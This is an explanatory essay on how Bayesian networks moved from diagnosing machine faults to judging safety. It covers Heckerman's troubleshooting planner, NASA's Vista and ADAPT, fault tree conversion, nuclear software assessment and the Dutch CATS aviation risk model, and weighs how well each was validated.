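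### What machines offer that patients don't

Engineers know how a machine is put together because they designed it. *A Probabilistic Approach to Hierarchical Model-based Diagnosis* (Srinivas, 2013; first presented in 1994) describes how to build a network directly from a system's schematic. Each component becomes a small network in which the output depends on the inputs and on the component's mode, such as working or broken. Joining these small networks in the same way as the components gives the whole network. An earlier paper on digital circuits, *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013; first presented in 1993), points out that if someone adds a device to the circuit, the modeller can add a node instead of starting again.

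Nobody has a schematic like this for the human body. Finn Jensen, who worked on the nerve-and-muscle network MUNIN, wrote the foreword to *Bayesian Networks*, a 2008 collection of applications edited by Pourret, Naim and Marcot. He recalls that the team expected that getting a network out of conversations with experts would be quite simple, and adds, "We were wrong". But a schematic is incomplete too, because it shows only the connections that the designers intended. It won't show that a leaking pipe drips onto a circuit board.

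Parts also come in thousands of identical copies, so manufacturers and operators can count how often they fail. If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A part that fails once per million hours has about a 1% chance of failing within its first 10,000 hours. Engineers can use such figures as priors without asking an expert to guess. The records are less useful for a new design. They are also less useful for a part that wears out, because the formula assumes that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

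A repair also tests the diagnosis. If a mechanic replaces the fuel pump and the car starts, the pump was probably at fault. Medical treatment is a weaker test, because a patient who gets better might have recovered anyway. Repairs can mislead too, since the mechanic may have pushed a loose connector back into place while fitting the new pump, but a workshop gets this kind of evidence from almost every job.

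### Which part to try first

A mechanic mainly wants to know what to do next, and the most probable fault isn't always the best one to check first. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) therefore treats the problem as a search for the repair plan with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose exactly one of three parts is broken, replacing it always fixes the machine, and the mechanic can tell after each replacement whether the machine runs.

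| Part | Probability of being at fault | Cost of replacing | Probability ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.2 | 50 | 0.004 |

Starting with the most probable fault means trying A, then B, then C. The mechanic always pays 100 for A, has a 50% chance of paying 20 for B, and has a 20% chance of paying 50 for C, so the expected cost is 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. If she tries B first, then A, then C, the expected cost is 20 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 100.

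The best order is to try the parts in descending order of probability divided by cost. To see why, take any two parts that are next to each other in the order. Trying A before B saves the cost of B whenever A is at fault, which is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average. Trying B before A saves the cost of A whenever B is at fault, which is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. B should therefore go first, and the difference of 20 is exactly the gap between the two plans. In general, part i should come before part j if

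p_i × C_j > p_j × C_i, which is the same as p_i / C_i > p_j / C_j.

Swapping any two adjacent parts that break this rule lowers the expected cost, so no order has a lower expected cost than one that follows the rule throughout. Heckerman and colleagues credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with showing that the rule holds for any number of parts.

### Where the rule fails

The rule requires the cost of each repair to be independent of the others. Suppose that A and C are behind the same cover, and that opening it accounts for 40 of the cost of each. Whichever of the two the mechanic replaces second is now 40 cheaper. The rule's order of B, A, C costs 92 on average, but B, C, A costs 85.

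The rule also doesn't account for tests. Suppose the mechanic can pay 10 to find out for certain whether A is at fault. If it is, she replaces it for 100. If it isn't, the probabilities of B and C rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and trying B and then C costs 40 on average. Testing first therefore brings the expected cost down to 10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 80. But if the test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether or not A is at fault, testing first costs 97 on average and is barely worth doing.

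If several parts can be broken at once, replacing one of them may not fix the machine, and each failed repair changes the probabilities for the other parts in a more complicated way. It is possible in principle to work out every sequence of tests and repairs, but a machine with only five parts and three tests has nearly 340,000 of them.

Heckerman and colleagues settled for an approximation. Their program recalculates the probabilities after every step and picks the part with the highest ratio of the probability that it is faulty to its cost. If the mechanic can inspect a part before replacing it, the program calculates that cost by multiplying the replacement cost by the probability that the part is faulty, then adding the cost of the inspection. The program also evaluates each further test and recommends one if it lowers the expected cost of the repairs by more than its price. It assumes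 that this test will be the last, so it can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. It can also recommend calling in someone who is certain to fix the machine at a fixed price.

A repair changes the machine, so the program has to predict the effect of an action as well as interpret evidence. Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads empty. Before the reading, there was a 10% chance that the tank was empty and, independently, a 2% chance that the gauge was stuck on empty. The reading raises the probability of a stuck gauge to 17%, so after the driver fills the tank, the gauge has an 83% chance of showing fuel. A program that ignored the first reading would give 98%. To get 83%, Heckerman and colleagues include the fuel and the reading twice, before and after the action, and link both readings to a single node for the condition of the gauge, which filling the tank can't change. This works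 only if the network's arrows point from cause to effect.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1996) extended the approach to changes that help diagnose a fault without repairing it. For example, someone whose document won't print can try printing from a different program to help find out whether the first program is causing the problem.

### How well did troubleshooting work?

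Heckerman and colleagues applied their method to printing problems, copier feeders, gas turbines and cars that won't start. They measured the savings for cars, using 1,000 simulated breakdowns. Repairs planned with their method cost an average of $154 per breakdown, compared with $457 for replacing parts at random and $298 for following a fixed order. If the fault had always been known, the average would have been $127, only $27 less than with their method.

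These results are good evidence that the approximations work, but weaker evidence that the method would save a garage that much money. The simulated breakdowns came from the same network that the planner used, so the planner's probabilities were necessarily correct. The fixed order was also a weak baseline, because it started with whichever part was cheapest to inspect, regardless of how likely that part was to be broken, and an experienced mechanic would surely do better.

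Nearly thirty years later, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) tried a similar approach on an industrial printer. Its program lists the tests that would reduce uncertainty most for the least cost and effort, and the service engineer keeps testing until a repair makes sense. TNO writes that the idea "sounds easy and is certainly not new" but has many pitfalls in practice, and much of the report is about how to avoid them. A machine's design evidently doesn't provide everything a diagnostic model needs.

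### Vista and the space shuttle's engines

Mistakes in diagnosing a printer do little harm, but engineers soon used the method where mistakes could be serious. The Vista project began in 1991 to help flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston monitor the space shuttle's propulsion systems. These engineers watched pressures, temperatures, voltages and currents from many sensors. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, they had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean.

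*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first presented in 1995) describes the networks behind Vista, which model faults in the sensors as well as in the engines. A low pressure reading can mean that the pressure is low or that the sensor is broken, and experienced engineers knew how to tell the difference. Some sensors produce a wave-like signal when they fail. If a reading goes up when the quantity it measures can only go down, the sensor is probably at fault. A network can combine such clues with readings from elsewhere in the engine. This matters because shutting down a healthy engine may be as dangerous as running a faulty one.

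Vista went into service in 1993, after laboratory tests of a prototype. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista displayed possible faults ranked by probability and possible actions ranked by expected value. The value of an action depended on how long the fault had lasted, because an expert had estimated how quickly the risk of an explosion would grow if the engine kept firing.

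It also used the networks to choose how much data to put on the screen, because an engineer in a crisis loses time by reading figures that don't matter. Horvitz and Barry calculate the value of showing an extra reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing to fire a faulty engine does 100 units of harm, and stopping does 20 whether or not the engine is faulty. The readings on the screen suggest a 10% chance of a fault, so the engineer continues. The computer has another reading that raises the chance to 60%. If she doesn't see it, she continues, with an expected harm of 60. If she sees it, she stops, with a harm of 20, so displaying it is worth 40 units, minus the harm from any delay while she reads it. If the reading had raised the chance only to 15%, she would have continued anyway, and displaying it would have wasted her time.

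Horvitz and Barry write that the combination of probabilities and adjustable displays "has worked well in Vista". Barry worked in the propulsion section at the Johnson Space Center, so this view comes partly from outside the laboratory, but it's still the developers' own. The shuttle flew only a few times a year and serious engine trouble was rare, so they had few real emergencies to learn from.

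### Creating faults on purpose

When engineers have too few failures to study, they can cause more, which doctors can't do to patients. NASA's Ames Research Center built a test bed called ADAPT, which generates, stores and distributes power as a spacecraft's electrical system would. Researchers can create the same fault repeatedly and see whether a program finds it. Because they caused the fault, they know the right answer without relying on an expert's opinion. *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed* compares ten diagnostic algorithms on ADAPT in this way.

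In an international competition in 2009, a Bayesian network program called ProDiagnose got the highest score in both tiers of the industrial track, one with nine entrants and the other with six. Its developers reported that it was over 96% accurate on two power systems based on ADAPT and took less than a second, on average, to make a diagnosis. To make it fast, they converted the network in advance into a fixed set of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit, so that little computation is left when a reading arrives.

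This is much stronger evidence than MUNIN's agreement with specialists on 30 cases, because ProDiagnose competed against other methods on the same faults and the organisers knew the true answers. The main limitation is that people chose which faults to create. The score is weak evidence of how ProDiagnose would handle faults that nobody thought of, and its accuracy could differ on a real spacecraft with a different mix of faults. The model's nodes also have only a few fixed states, so a sensor that reads slightly too high is harder to represent than one that has stopped working, and the team had to add special structures for such cases.

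Power systems remain an active subject. *Smart Fault Detection in Nanosatellite Electrical Power System* (2026) covers very small satellites and cites a 2013 Bayesian network for satellite power systems.

### Turning a fault tree into a Bayesian network

Reliability engineers had long used fault trees to show how component failures combine, and they adopted Bayesian networks later than AI researchers did. As late as 2001, Bobbio and colleagues wrote in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping Fault Trees* that Bayesian networks had received little attention in their field. They showed that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network.

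Portinale and Bobbio (2013; first presented in 1999), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, work through the conversion for an industrial controller. It has three channels that process the same signal, each with its own processor, and a device called the voter, which goes with the majority. The system fails if the voter fails, if two channels fail or if both power supplies fail. The conversion has three steps:

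1. Each basic component failure becomes a node without parents. If the same component appears in several places in the fault tree, it still gets only one node. Its prior is the probability that it has failed by a chosen time, from the formula 1 − e^(−λt).
2. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs.
3. The gate's logic fills in the table. For an AND gate, the probability of failure is 1 if all the parents have failed and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, it is 1 if any parent has failed. For a "two out of three" gate, it is 1 if at least two have.

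At this point the network gives the same answers as the fault tree. After 400,000 hours, or about 46 years, the controller has a 22% chance of having failed. But if an engineer finds that the system has failed, the network can also work backwards to update the probability that each component has failed.

| Component (each unit) | Chance of having failed | Chance given that the system has failed |
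|---|---|---|
| Processor | 17.5% | 38.4% |
| Power supply | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Digital input | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| Digital output | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| Voter | 2.6% | 11.8% |

Input units fail more often than output units, but when the system is down, an output unit is more likely to have failed. The controller has more backup for its inputs, so a broken input unit is less likely to bring the system down. The voter has no backup, so the probability that it has failed rises more than fourfold once the system is down.

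Fault tree programs normally list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that bring the system down. This controller has 59 of them. A network can instead rank complete explanations by probability, each giving the condition of every component. In the 18th most probable, all three processors have failed and everything else works. This isn't a minimal cut set, because two failed processors would be enough, but a repair team would want to know about it.

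A network can also represent uncertain gates. Suppose the controller shares a spare power supply with other systems, and the spare is free 30% of the time. Losing both main supplies then brings the system down with probability 0.7 instead of 1. An ordinary fault tree gate can't represent this, but a network can if you change one number in a noisy-OR table. Portinale and Bobbio also add a leak probability of 0.0001 for failures from unlisted causes.

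The most important gain is probably in handling common causes, where a single event damages several parts that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from floods that disable both, the probability is about 11 in 10,000. An engineer can include such a flood in a fault tree by repeating it under each pump. This method gets clumsier when the common cause only sometimes does damage, as in Portinale and Bobbio's example of a power supply that fails by producing too high a voltage, which destroys each processor with a probability of two-thirds. A network can represent this with an arrow from each power supply to each processor and a third state for the power supply.

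The extra freedom creates more chances for mistakes. In the same example, Portinale and Bobbio also set the probability that a dead power supply disables a processor to 1. Taken literally, this means that losing one supply stops all three processors, even though the controller has a second supply to prevent that. A fault tree represents the backup explicitly with an AND gate above the two supplies, but the new arrows in the network bypass that gate, and the calculation still runs with the wrong number.

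## How did the method move from diagnosing faults to judging safety?

In the 1990s, researchers began to use Bayesian networks to judge safety as well as to diagnose faults. A mechanic or a doctor starts with something that has gone wrong and looks for the cause. A safety assessor has to judge, before a system goes into service, how likely it is to fail dangerously, even though it may never have failed. The mathematics is the same, but the assessor has no symptom to start from and no later repair to show whether the judgement was right.

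Software made the problem urgent. Engineers can count how often identical pumps break, but software doesn't wear out. It fails because of design mistakes, which every copy shares. An assessor can still use probability to express her uncertainty about which mistakes remain and how soon someone will trigger one, though some engineers concluded that probability doesn't apply to software.

Neil, Littlewood and Fenton, in *Applying Bayesian Belief Networks to System Dependability Assessment*, criticise the way safety standards avoided putting a probability on software failure. A draft international standard of the time defined four safety levels for a whole system by ranges of probability. The highest level required a chance of failure below 1 in 10 million per hour. For the software inside the system, the standard described the same levels only in words, from "low" to "very high". Testing could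 not establish a probability as low as 1 in 10 million per hour, because 10 million hours is more than 1,100 years.

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson had adapted fault trees to software to look for paths through a program that lead to a dangerous output. She argued that engineers who find such a path should remove it instead of estimating its probability. Neil and colleagues agree that it should be removed, but point out that a risk estimate mostly concerns faults that nobody has found.

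### Combining different kinds of evidence

Besides test results, assessors already considered how the developers worked, how skilled the staff were, how good the specifications were and how similar systems had performed, but they weighed all this in their heads. DATUM, a three-year British project that began in 1993, aimed to make the weighing explicit. It involved City University in London, Royal Holloway and Lloyd's Register, which assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment.

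Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*, explain why they chose Bayesian probability over fuzzy sets, possibility theory and Dempster–Shafer theory. Their main worry about Dempster–Shafer theory was that it could not account for connections between pieces of evidence. For example, a good test report and a good audit may both be the work of one careful manager, so treating them as independent would make the system look safer than it is.

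In *Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks*, Fenton and Neil (2004) use a network to combine evidence about the safety of a component that the operator of a critical system might buy. Before any evidence is entered, the estimated chance that the component will cause no safety failures in ten years is 48%. If the supplier is excellent, the requirements are moderately complex and the component will be in heavy use, the chance rises to 70%, still below the 95% the buyer wants. If the best possible testing then finds no faults, the chance rises above 95%, but if the testing turns out to have been very poor, it drops back to about 70%.

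This happens because the number of faults found depends both on how many there are and on how likely the testers are to find each one. Suppose a component has three faults. Testers who find each fault with probability 0.9 would miss all three 0.1% of the time, while testers who find each with probability 0.1 would miss them all 73% of the time. A clean result from the second group is therefore weak evidence that the component has no faults.

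Developers often argue that a new system deserves trust because their earlier ones worked well. The DATUM team also found, "rather depressingly", that such evidence can increase confidence only modestly. In a simplified example, suppose an assessor starts by considering every possible success rate equally likely, then learns that a developer's last ten systems all proved safe. Bayes' rule gives the next system a 92% chance of being safe. To reach 99.9%, she would need 998 safe systems in a row. She could reach it with fewer only by starting with a strong belief in the developer, which is what the track record was supposed to justify.

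### A network for nuclear software

The most detailed example from City University is a model for assessing computer systems that protect nuclear reactors, for instance by shutting a reactor down when it leaves its safe limits. The university's researchers built the model with P.-J. Courtois of AV Nuclear in Brussels. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) describe it in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. It represents the work of an independent assessor, working for the safety authority, who examines documents from the manufacturer and from the licensee, the company that will run the plant, and then recommends whether to allow the system into use.

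The network covers only the first stage of development, from the requirements to the specification of the computer system. It leaves out the writing and testing of the software, so it can't give the probability of an accident. Its 28 nodes form three groups, each built around a quantity the assessor can't observe.

| Stage | Central quantity | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Quality of the requirements | Hazard analysis report, plant experts' safety report |
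| Design | Performance of the design process | Designers' reputation and past systems, commercial pressure, reported resources |
| Specification | Safety adequacy of the specification | Unresolved issues from the licensee's checks, manufacturer's report on its own checks |

The structure resembles a medical network, with a hidden condition and visible signs. The network also allows for unreliable sources. Manufacturers' reports on their own checks nearly always look good, so the network has one node for how thorough the checks appear and another for how thorough they were. The resources a manufacturer reports are also only a clue to what it spent, and the assessor trusts the report less if the company was under commercial pressure.

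The assessor can normally observe 15 of the nodes, in a loose sense of "observe" that includes giving an opinion. The node for the designers' experience records how many similar systems they have had licensed without safety defects appearing later. For commercial pressure, the assessor chooses "high" or "low" according to their own opinion.

### Where the numbers came from

For most nodes, the expert assessor began with previous safety cases and counted how often each combination of states had occurred. Because there were few cases, the assessor then adjusted the frequencies to remove what looked like chance patterns. Other probability tables came directly from judgement, with some interpolation.

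One table gives the probability that the licensee's checks leave no unresolved issues. Careless checks would leave no unresolved issues in 95% of "wonderful" specifications and 10% of "awful" ones. For careful checks, the figures are 80% and 2%. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of "wonderful" against "awful" by 9.5 if the checks were careless and by 40 if they were careful. The expert gave figures for "awful", "OK" and "wonderful", and the team interpolated the figures for the two states in between. "Unsatisfactory", for example, is 15% of the way from "awful" to "OK".

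The hardest table was for the performance of the design process. This node has three states and five parents, which give 108 combinations and require 216 independent numbers. The 1997 report left the table unfinished. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, describe how they completed it:

1. The expert ranked the five parents by importance. The quality of the requirements came first, followed by the designers' competence and the complexity of the problem. Resources and design guidelines came last.
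2. The expert gave probabilities for the 27 combinations of the top three parents, assuming that resources were adequate and the guidelines had helped.
3. For each of the other two parents, an unfavourable state moves a fraction k of the probability of "OK" and "good" to "unsatisfactory".

For example, suppose the expert's figures for one combination are 10% unsatisfactory, 50% OK and 40% good. For designers of average competence working on a complex problem, the expert set k at 0.4 when resources were inadequate. The probabilities then become 46%, 30% and 24%. This method reduced the number of probabilities needed from 216 to 54, plus nine non-zero values of k.

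The expert also wanted k to be zero when the designers' past competence was low, so in that case extra resources make no difference. Littlewood and colleagues admit that moving the probability towards "unsatisfactory", instead of just away from "good", was somewhat arbitrary.

### What the examination found

After completing the tables, the team entered the worst plausible evidence and improved it step by step, expecting the results to improve too. At an early step, they changed the manufacturer's report on its checks from "unsatisfactory" to "good" and the designers' number of licensed systems from none to one. But the probability that the specification was "awful" rose from 15% to 46%.

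Littlewood and colleagues write that such a spike could come from a mistake in the tables or from a real consequence of the expert's beliefs that the expert hadn't noticed. Another possible explanation is that the two states differ in clarity as well as safety. "Awful" means that the document clearly has safety problems, while "unsatisfactory" means that it seems to have some but they are hard to pin down. At the step with the spike, the combined probability of the two states fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5%.

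The 1997 version had a milder form of the same oddity. A bad report from the manufacturer raised the combined probability of the two states from 36% to 61%, as expected, but lowered the probability of "awful" from 7.1% to 4.4%. Fenton and colleagues commented only on the overall loss of confidence.

The examination also showed that probabilities of zero could stop the network from responding to evidence. The expert had entered several zeros in the first draft. As a result, when two of the four reports on the requirements were superficial and two were average, the network gave a probability of 1 that the requirements were poor. No evidence about the design or the specification could change that result, just as no evidence could change a zero prior in the medical network QMR-DT.

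With the most favourable evidence, the probability of safety problems in the specification fell to about 0.12%. That figure depends almost entirely on the expert's judgement, and the team had no past specifications with known outcomes to compare it with. They called the network a "first, unvalidated version" and noted that modellers in medicine have more data. They also doubted that several experts would agree on such detailed tables.

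They were also concerned about tunnel vision, because experts may leave out a kind of evidence that is rarely available, then overlook it when it does turn up because the network has no node for it. They still report that building the network helped the expert question the criteria behind the assessments.

### TRACS and the move into transport

The City University researchers also applied the approach to military vehicles. When Britain's Ministry of Defence chose between competing designs, its advisers tested prototypes on a track and predicted each vehicle's reliability by adding up the expected failures of its parts. This sum left out how well the manufacturer designed and built vehicles, although two companies could get different reliability from the same gearbox.

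According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Improving System Reliability Prediction using Bayesian Nets*, the work began in October 1996 with £25,000 from the Defence Research Agency for a specification and sample networks, and led to a system called TRACS. In *Using Bayesian belief networks to predict the reliability of military vehicles*, Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2001) stress the value of predicting a vehicle's reliability early from its design and the manufacturer's capabilities, which can also help improve that reliability.

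TRACS builds a network for each proposed vehicle from templates, following the vehicle's arrangement of subsystems. Engineers enter what they know through a questionnaire, including any reliability data for the subsystems and their opinion of the manufacturer's design and production processes. The program then produces predictions and a record of the assumptions.

In *Managing Risk in the Modern World*, Fenton and Neil (2007) write that TRACS saves time and money by giving accurate predictions without track testing. They give no figures for its accuracy, and they ran Agena, the company that developed the system with the defence firm QinetiQ. But their claim is much easier to test than one about reactor software, because vehicles break down often enough for the army to compare the predictions with what happens in service.

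Agena reused many of the ideas from TRACS, including the questionnaire, in AgenaRisk, a general program for building Bayesian networks. Neil's consulting clients included NATS, the British air traffic control company. The 2007 report lists air traffic and railway safety among the method's newer uses. The European project SERENE had developed reusable building blocks for safety networks, with industrial safety assessors as partners.

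### Can anyone measure "design quality"?

The main objection to these networks is that many of their nodes have no agreed measure. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether anyone knows what it would mean for the requirements of a simple problem to be of higher quality than those of a complex one. The specialists behind the medical program Pathfinder could define "rare" cells by agreeing on a number of cells. Assessors have nothing similar to count when they judge the quality of requirements, so two of them could fill in the same table with different meanings of quality in mind.

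Neil and colleagues reply that assessors already rely on such quantities when they use unaided judgement, and that people are unreliable at combining so much evidence in their heads. A network at least shows others what the assessor assumed. In DATUM's case study with Lloyd's Register, assessors found it easier to explain their reasoning, and building the networks led them to improve the safety case.

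An example table in the DATUM paper unintentionally supports this reply. It gives heavily used software a 50% chance of low reliability if it has few faults, but only 30% if it has a medium number. More faults should not make software more reliable, so someone probably swapped two columns. Any reader can spot the mistake because the table states the probabilities, but nobody could spot it if an assessor had never written them down.

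This is a good argument for writing judgements down, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Neil and colleagues themselves complain that nobody can check a forecast that a system is "on the whole fairly risk-free", because the words are too vague. A 60% chance that a specification is "good" has much the same problem, because "good" is vague too. Fenton and colleagues accept that the predictions still can't be validated without operational testing. The nuclear network defines only a few nodes, such as the designers' experience, by things that people can count. Defining more nodes this way would make its assumptions easier to check.

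## What have Bayesian networks contributed to air traffic safety?

Aviation has far better records than reactor software. Regulators hold files on tens of thousands of accidents and incidents, and radar follows most airliners from take-off to landing. Researchers have used these records to build two kinds of Bayesian network. One kind models why accidents happen and how often. The largest example is a Dutch model called CATS, which its builders could not test against independent data. The other kind, whose predictions are much easier to check, models how aircraft move when they come near each other, so that engineers can test collision warnings in simulation.

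### How a crash led to a legal requirement

On 4 October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter lost two engines after leaving Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and crashed into an apartment building. Four people on board and 39 on the ground died. Schiphol was planning to expand, and the government had already promised that growth would not increase the risk to people living nearby.

Roelen (2008), in *Causal risk models of air transport*, describes the trouble this promise caused. Officials could calculate the chance of a crash that kills many people on the ground, but every limit they suggested for it proved unattainable almost at once. Traffic was growing, and airlines could not control the increasing number of buildings around the airport.

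The existing calculation used average accident rates. It could show where not to build houses, but it left out the causes of accidents, so nobody could use it to estimate how much a new warning system would help. In 2001 parliament amended the Aviation Act to require a causal model, which was supposed to show that more traffic would not increase the potential for disaster.

The aviation industry soon stopped contributing, partly because it expected the ministry to use the model for enforcement. About 95% of the flights at Schiphol already used the most modern class of aircraft, so if the calculated risk had come too close to a limit, the only practical remedy would have been to cut flights. Roelen, who helped build CATS, also says that the ministry and parliament had misunderstood what such a model could do. The government relaxed the requirement in 2003, and a further amendment in 2004 shifted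 the model's focus to the safety of the flights themselves.

The project ran from July 2005 to October 2008 under Delft University of Technology, with the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, the risk consultancy DNV and others. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) is its final report.

### From 33 scenarios to one network

The team first drew event trees for 33 accident scenarios. Each starts with a problem, such as an engine failure or two aircraft on a collision course. In one scenario, a pilot becomes disoriented and misjudges the aircraft's tilt. The team estimated that this happens 8.4 times in 100 million flights and that the crew then fails to keep control 38% of the time, which gives 3.2 crashes per 100 million flights.

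A fault tree then breaks down each of these events into causes. Several barriers normally prevent disorientation from causing a crash, including the autopilot, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt, and the second pilot. The team went through ten accidents and noted why each barrier had failed. In Bahrain in August 2000, the captain of a Gulf Air Airbus had switched off the autopilot on a moonless night. He wrongly felt the nose rising and pushed it down at 1,000 feet. The first officer called out that the aircraft was flying too fast for its flaps, but the captain did not respond.

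The team worked through the fault trees from the top down, taking the overall frequency of each event from accident records and dividing it among the causes according to how often each cause appeared in investigation reports. The totals match the accident records because they were taken from them, so the match is not evidence that the division among causes is right.

Finally, they converted all the event trees and fault trees into a single Bayesian network with about 1,400 nodes and 5,000 arrows. They did this mainly to represent influences such as fatigue, which makes many mistakes during a flight more likely without making any of them certain.

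The ministry's report illustrates this with two components, each backed up by a human operator. The system fails if either component breaks and its operator doesn't correct the problem. The same training and fatigue affect both operators, so their chances of error rise and fall together. When training is set at 150 hours over three years, the average probability of system failure drops from 5.9 to 2.8 in 10,000. The link between the operators makes little difference by itself, since removing it lowers the 95th percentile of the failure probability by only about 5%. The main benefit is that an analyst can estimate how more training would affect the whole system.

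### Correlations instead of tables

Conditional probability tables would have been unmanageable for human error. In the flight crew model, error has five parents, and even if each had only five states, the table would have 3,125 rows. The team therefore let most quantities vary continuously and gave each arrow a single number, a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly high values of one quantity go with high values of another. When a node has several parents, each correlation after the first takes account of the parents already considered. The crew model has 13 nodes and needs only 13 correlations, plus a distribution for each node.

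Experts could supply these numbers by answering fairly simple questions. For example, the team asked a pilot how likely the number of abandoned landings was to be above its median when the distance between two landing aircraft was above its median. An answer of 50% means no connection. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, an answer of 15% corresponds to a rank correlation of about −0.88.

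The method assumes that each influence has an effect in only one direction. But pilots may make more mistakes both when they are overloaded and when they are bored, and a single correlation between workload and error could then be near zero even though workload matters a great deal.

### Pilots, controllers and mechanics

CATS has more than 100 points where someone must act correctly to prevent an accident. The probability that the person fails is calculated by one of three smaller networks, for the flight crew, the air traffic controller and the maintenance technician. The team wanted to avoid vague nodes like "design quality", which the nuclear software network uses, so it looked for things that people can count or measure.

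| Influence on the flight crew | How CATS measures it |
|---|---|
| Training | Days since the last refresher course |
| Fatigue | Sleepiness on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Weather | Rainfall in millimetres per hour |
| Communication | How often the two pilots have different mother tongues |
| Workload | How often the crew has to consult the emergency procedures |
| Cockpit design | Generation of the aircraft, from 1 to 4 |

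Defining "weather" as rainfall lets two experts mean the same thing by the word, but it leaves out fog and wind. Most pilots who later worked with these definitions found it hard to think of workload only as consulting emergency procedures. The team left out safety culture, which many people in aviation consider vital, because nobody could say how to measure it.

In a preliminary version, the chance that the crew mishandles a landing was 1.25% per flight. It fell to 0.33% with a captain who had flown 25,000 hours and a first officer who had flown 18,000. The distribution of pilots' experience came from airlines, but two experts estimated the effect of experience on error, so this improvement rests on their judgment. The final version used five experts each for crews and controllers, but only one could be found for maintenance. According to the report, the elicitation method needs 25 experts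 for reliable results, and the single maintenance expert is "obviously insufficient".

CATS also includes the effect of airline management on crews. For fatigue, the team listed 14 measures and had seven experienced pilots compare them in pairs, dropping pilots whose answers were too inconsistent. Comfortable accommodation at stopovers got the highest weight, 18.6%. Limits on duty hours got 10.4%, and alcohol and drug checks 0.3%. The pilots also estimated that average sleepiness would be 3.2 on the seven-point scale if an airline took none of these measures and 1.73 if it took all of them. Comfortable accommodation alone would therefore bring the average down to 3.2 − 0.186 × (3.2 − 1.73), or about 2.9.

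This calculation assumes that the benefits can be added together, but a pilot who has slept well in a good hotel may gain less from a rest area on the aircraft. The team also didn't know which measures airlines already had in place, so they had to start from an imaginary airline with none. The pilots agreed with each other more than chance would explain, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

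### Where the other numbers came from

CATS needed a few thousand numbers. Most of the accident data covered 1990 to 2003 and came from an insurance database and from the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose files held about 35,000 accidents and incidents. Airlines' fault reports showed how often things go wrong without an accident. Accident data alone may show that an instrument failed in 20 crashes, but not whether it also failed in 200 or 200,000 safe flights. Observers who rode in cockpits on ordinary flights provided some further evidence about crew errors.

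Even these large files had gaps. Only a few per cent of the records of accidents in which an airliner flew into the ground while fully under control mentioned the ground-proximity warning system. The team had to go back to the original investigation reports where it could get them. The estimate for the event "autopilot incorrectly used" in the disorientation scenario depends on one accident, and its 90% uncertainty range covers a factor of nearly 100.

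The software partly makes up for this by colour-coding each number by its source, so users can see whether a result depends on data or opinion. Green numbers come directly from counts of events and flights, yellow ones come from expert judgement, and two other colours cover the range in between.

Users can also adapt the average flight to a particular case, such as an old aircraft in bad weather, and the program multiplies the relevant probabilities by preset factors. It treats most of these factors as independent, although they often aren't. For example, new aircraft usually have newer warning systems, so a user who selects both may count part of the benefit twice. According to the report, such combinations may exaggerate the differences between cases.

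### How far was CATS checked?

The final report goes through eight kinds of check.

| Question | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Does the software calculate correctly? | Calculated each fault tree both downwards and upwards, then rebuilt it as a network |
| Does it reproduce known accident rates? | Adjusted it to match, but did not finish readjusting it after adding management |
| Does it predict data not used to build it? | Impossible, because the team had used all the data |
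| Do experts find it realistic? | Discussed several examples with advisers, who found no real anomalies |
| Is it right about specific real cases? | Postponed |
| Do changes to the inputs have sensible effects? | Found none that they could not explain, but wanted more testing |
| Does it agree with similar models? | Postponed |
| Do other scientists accept the approach? | Published papers |

The software checks were thorough and found real mistakes, but they show only that the program does what its developers intended. Matching known accident rates is also weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the team changed the model until it matched. When they linked different parts of the network, the totals moved away from the historical figures. They then corrected the largest contributors to bring the overall accident rate back in line, and accepted large percentage errors in some rarer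 outcomes.

CATS makes some predictions that could be tested against accidents after 2008. It predicts 5.6 fatal accidents per 10 million flights, or about one in 1.8 million. It also predicts that planes flying into the ground under control will make up a much smaller share of accidents than in the historical records, because it assumes that every airliner now has a modern terrain warning system.

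The team also admit that errors of a factor of 1.5 "build up quickly to orders of magnitude" as they pass through the model's layers. Six such errors in the same direction multiply to 1.5^6, or about 11. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and typically combine to a factor of about 2.7 over six layers. But they may well not be independent, because experts who are too optimistic about one safety measure are probably too optimistic about others.

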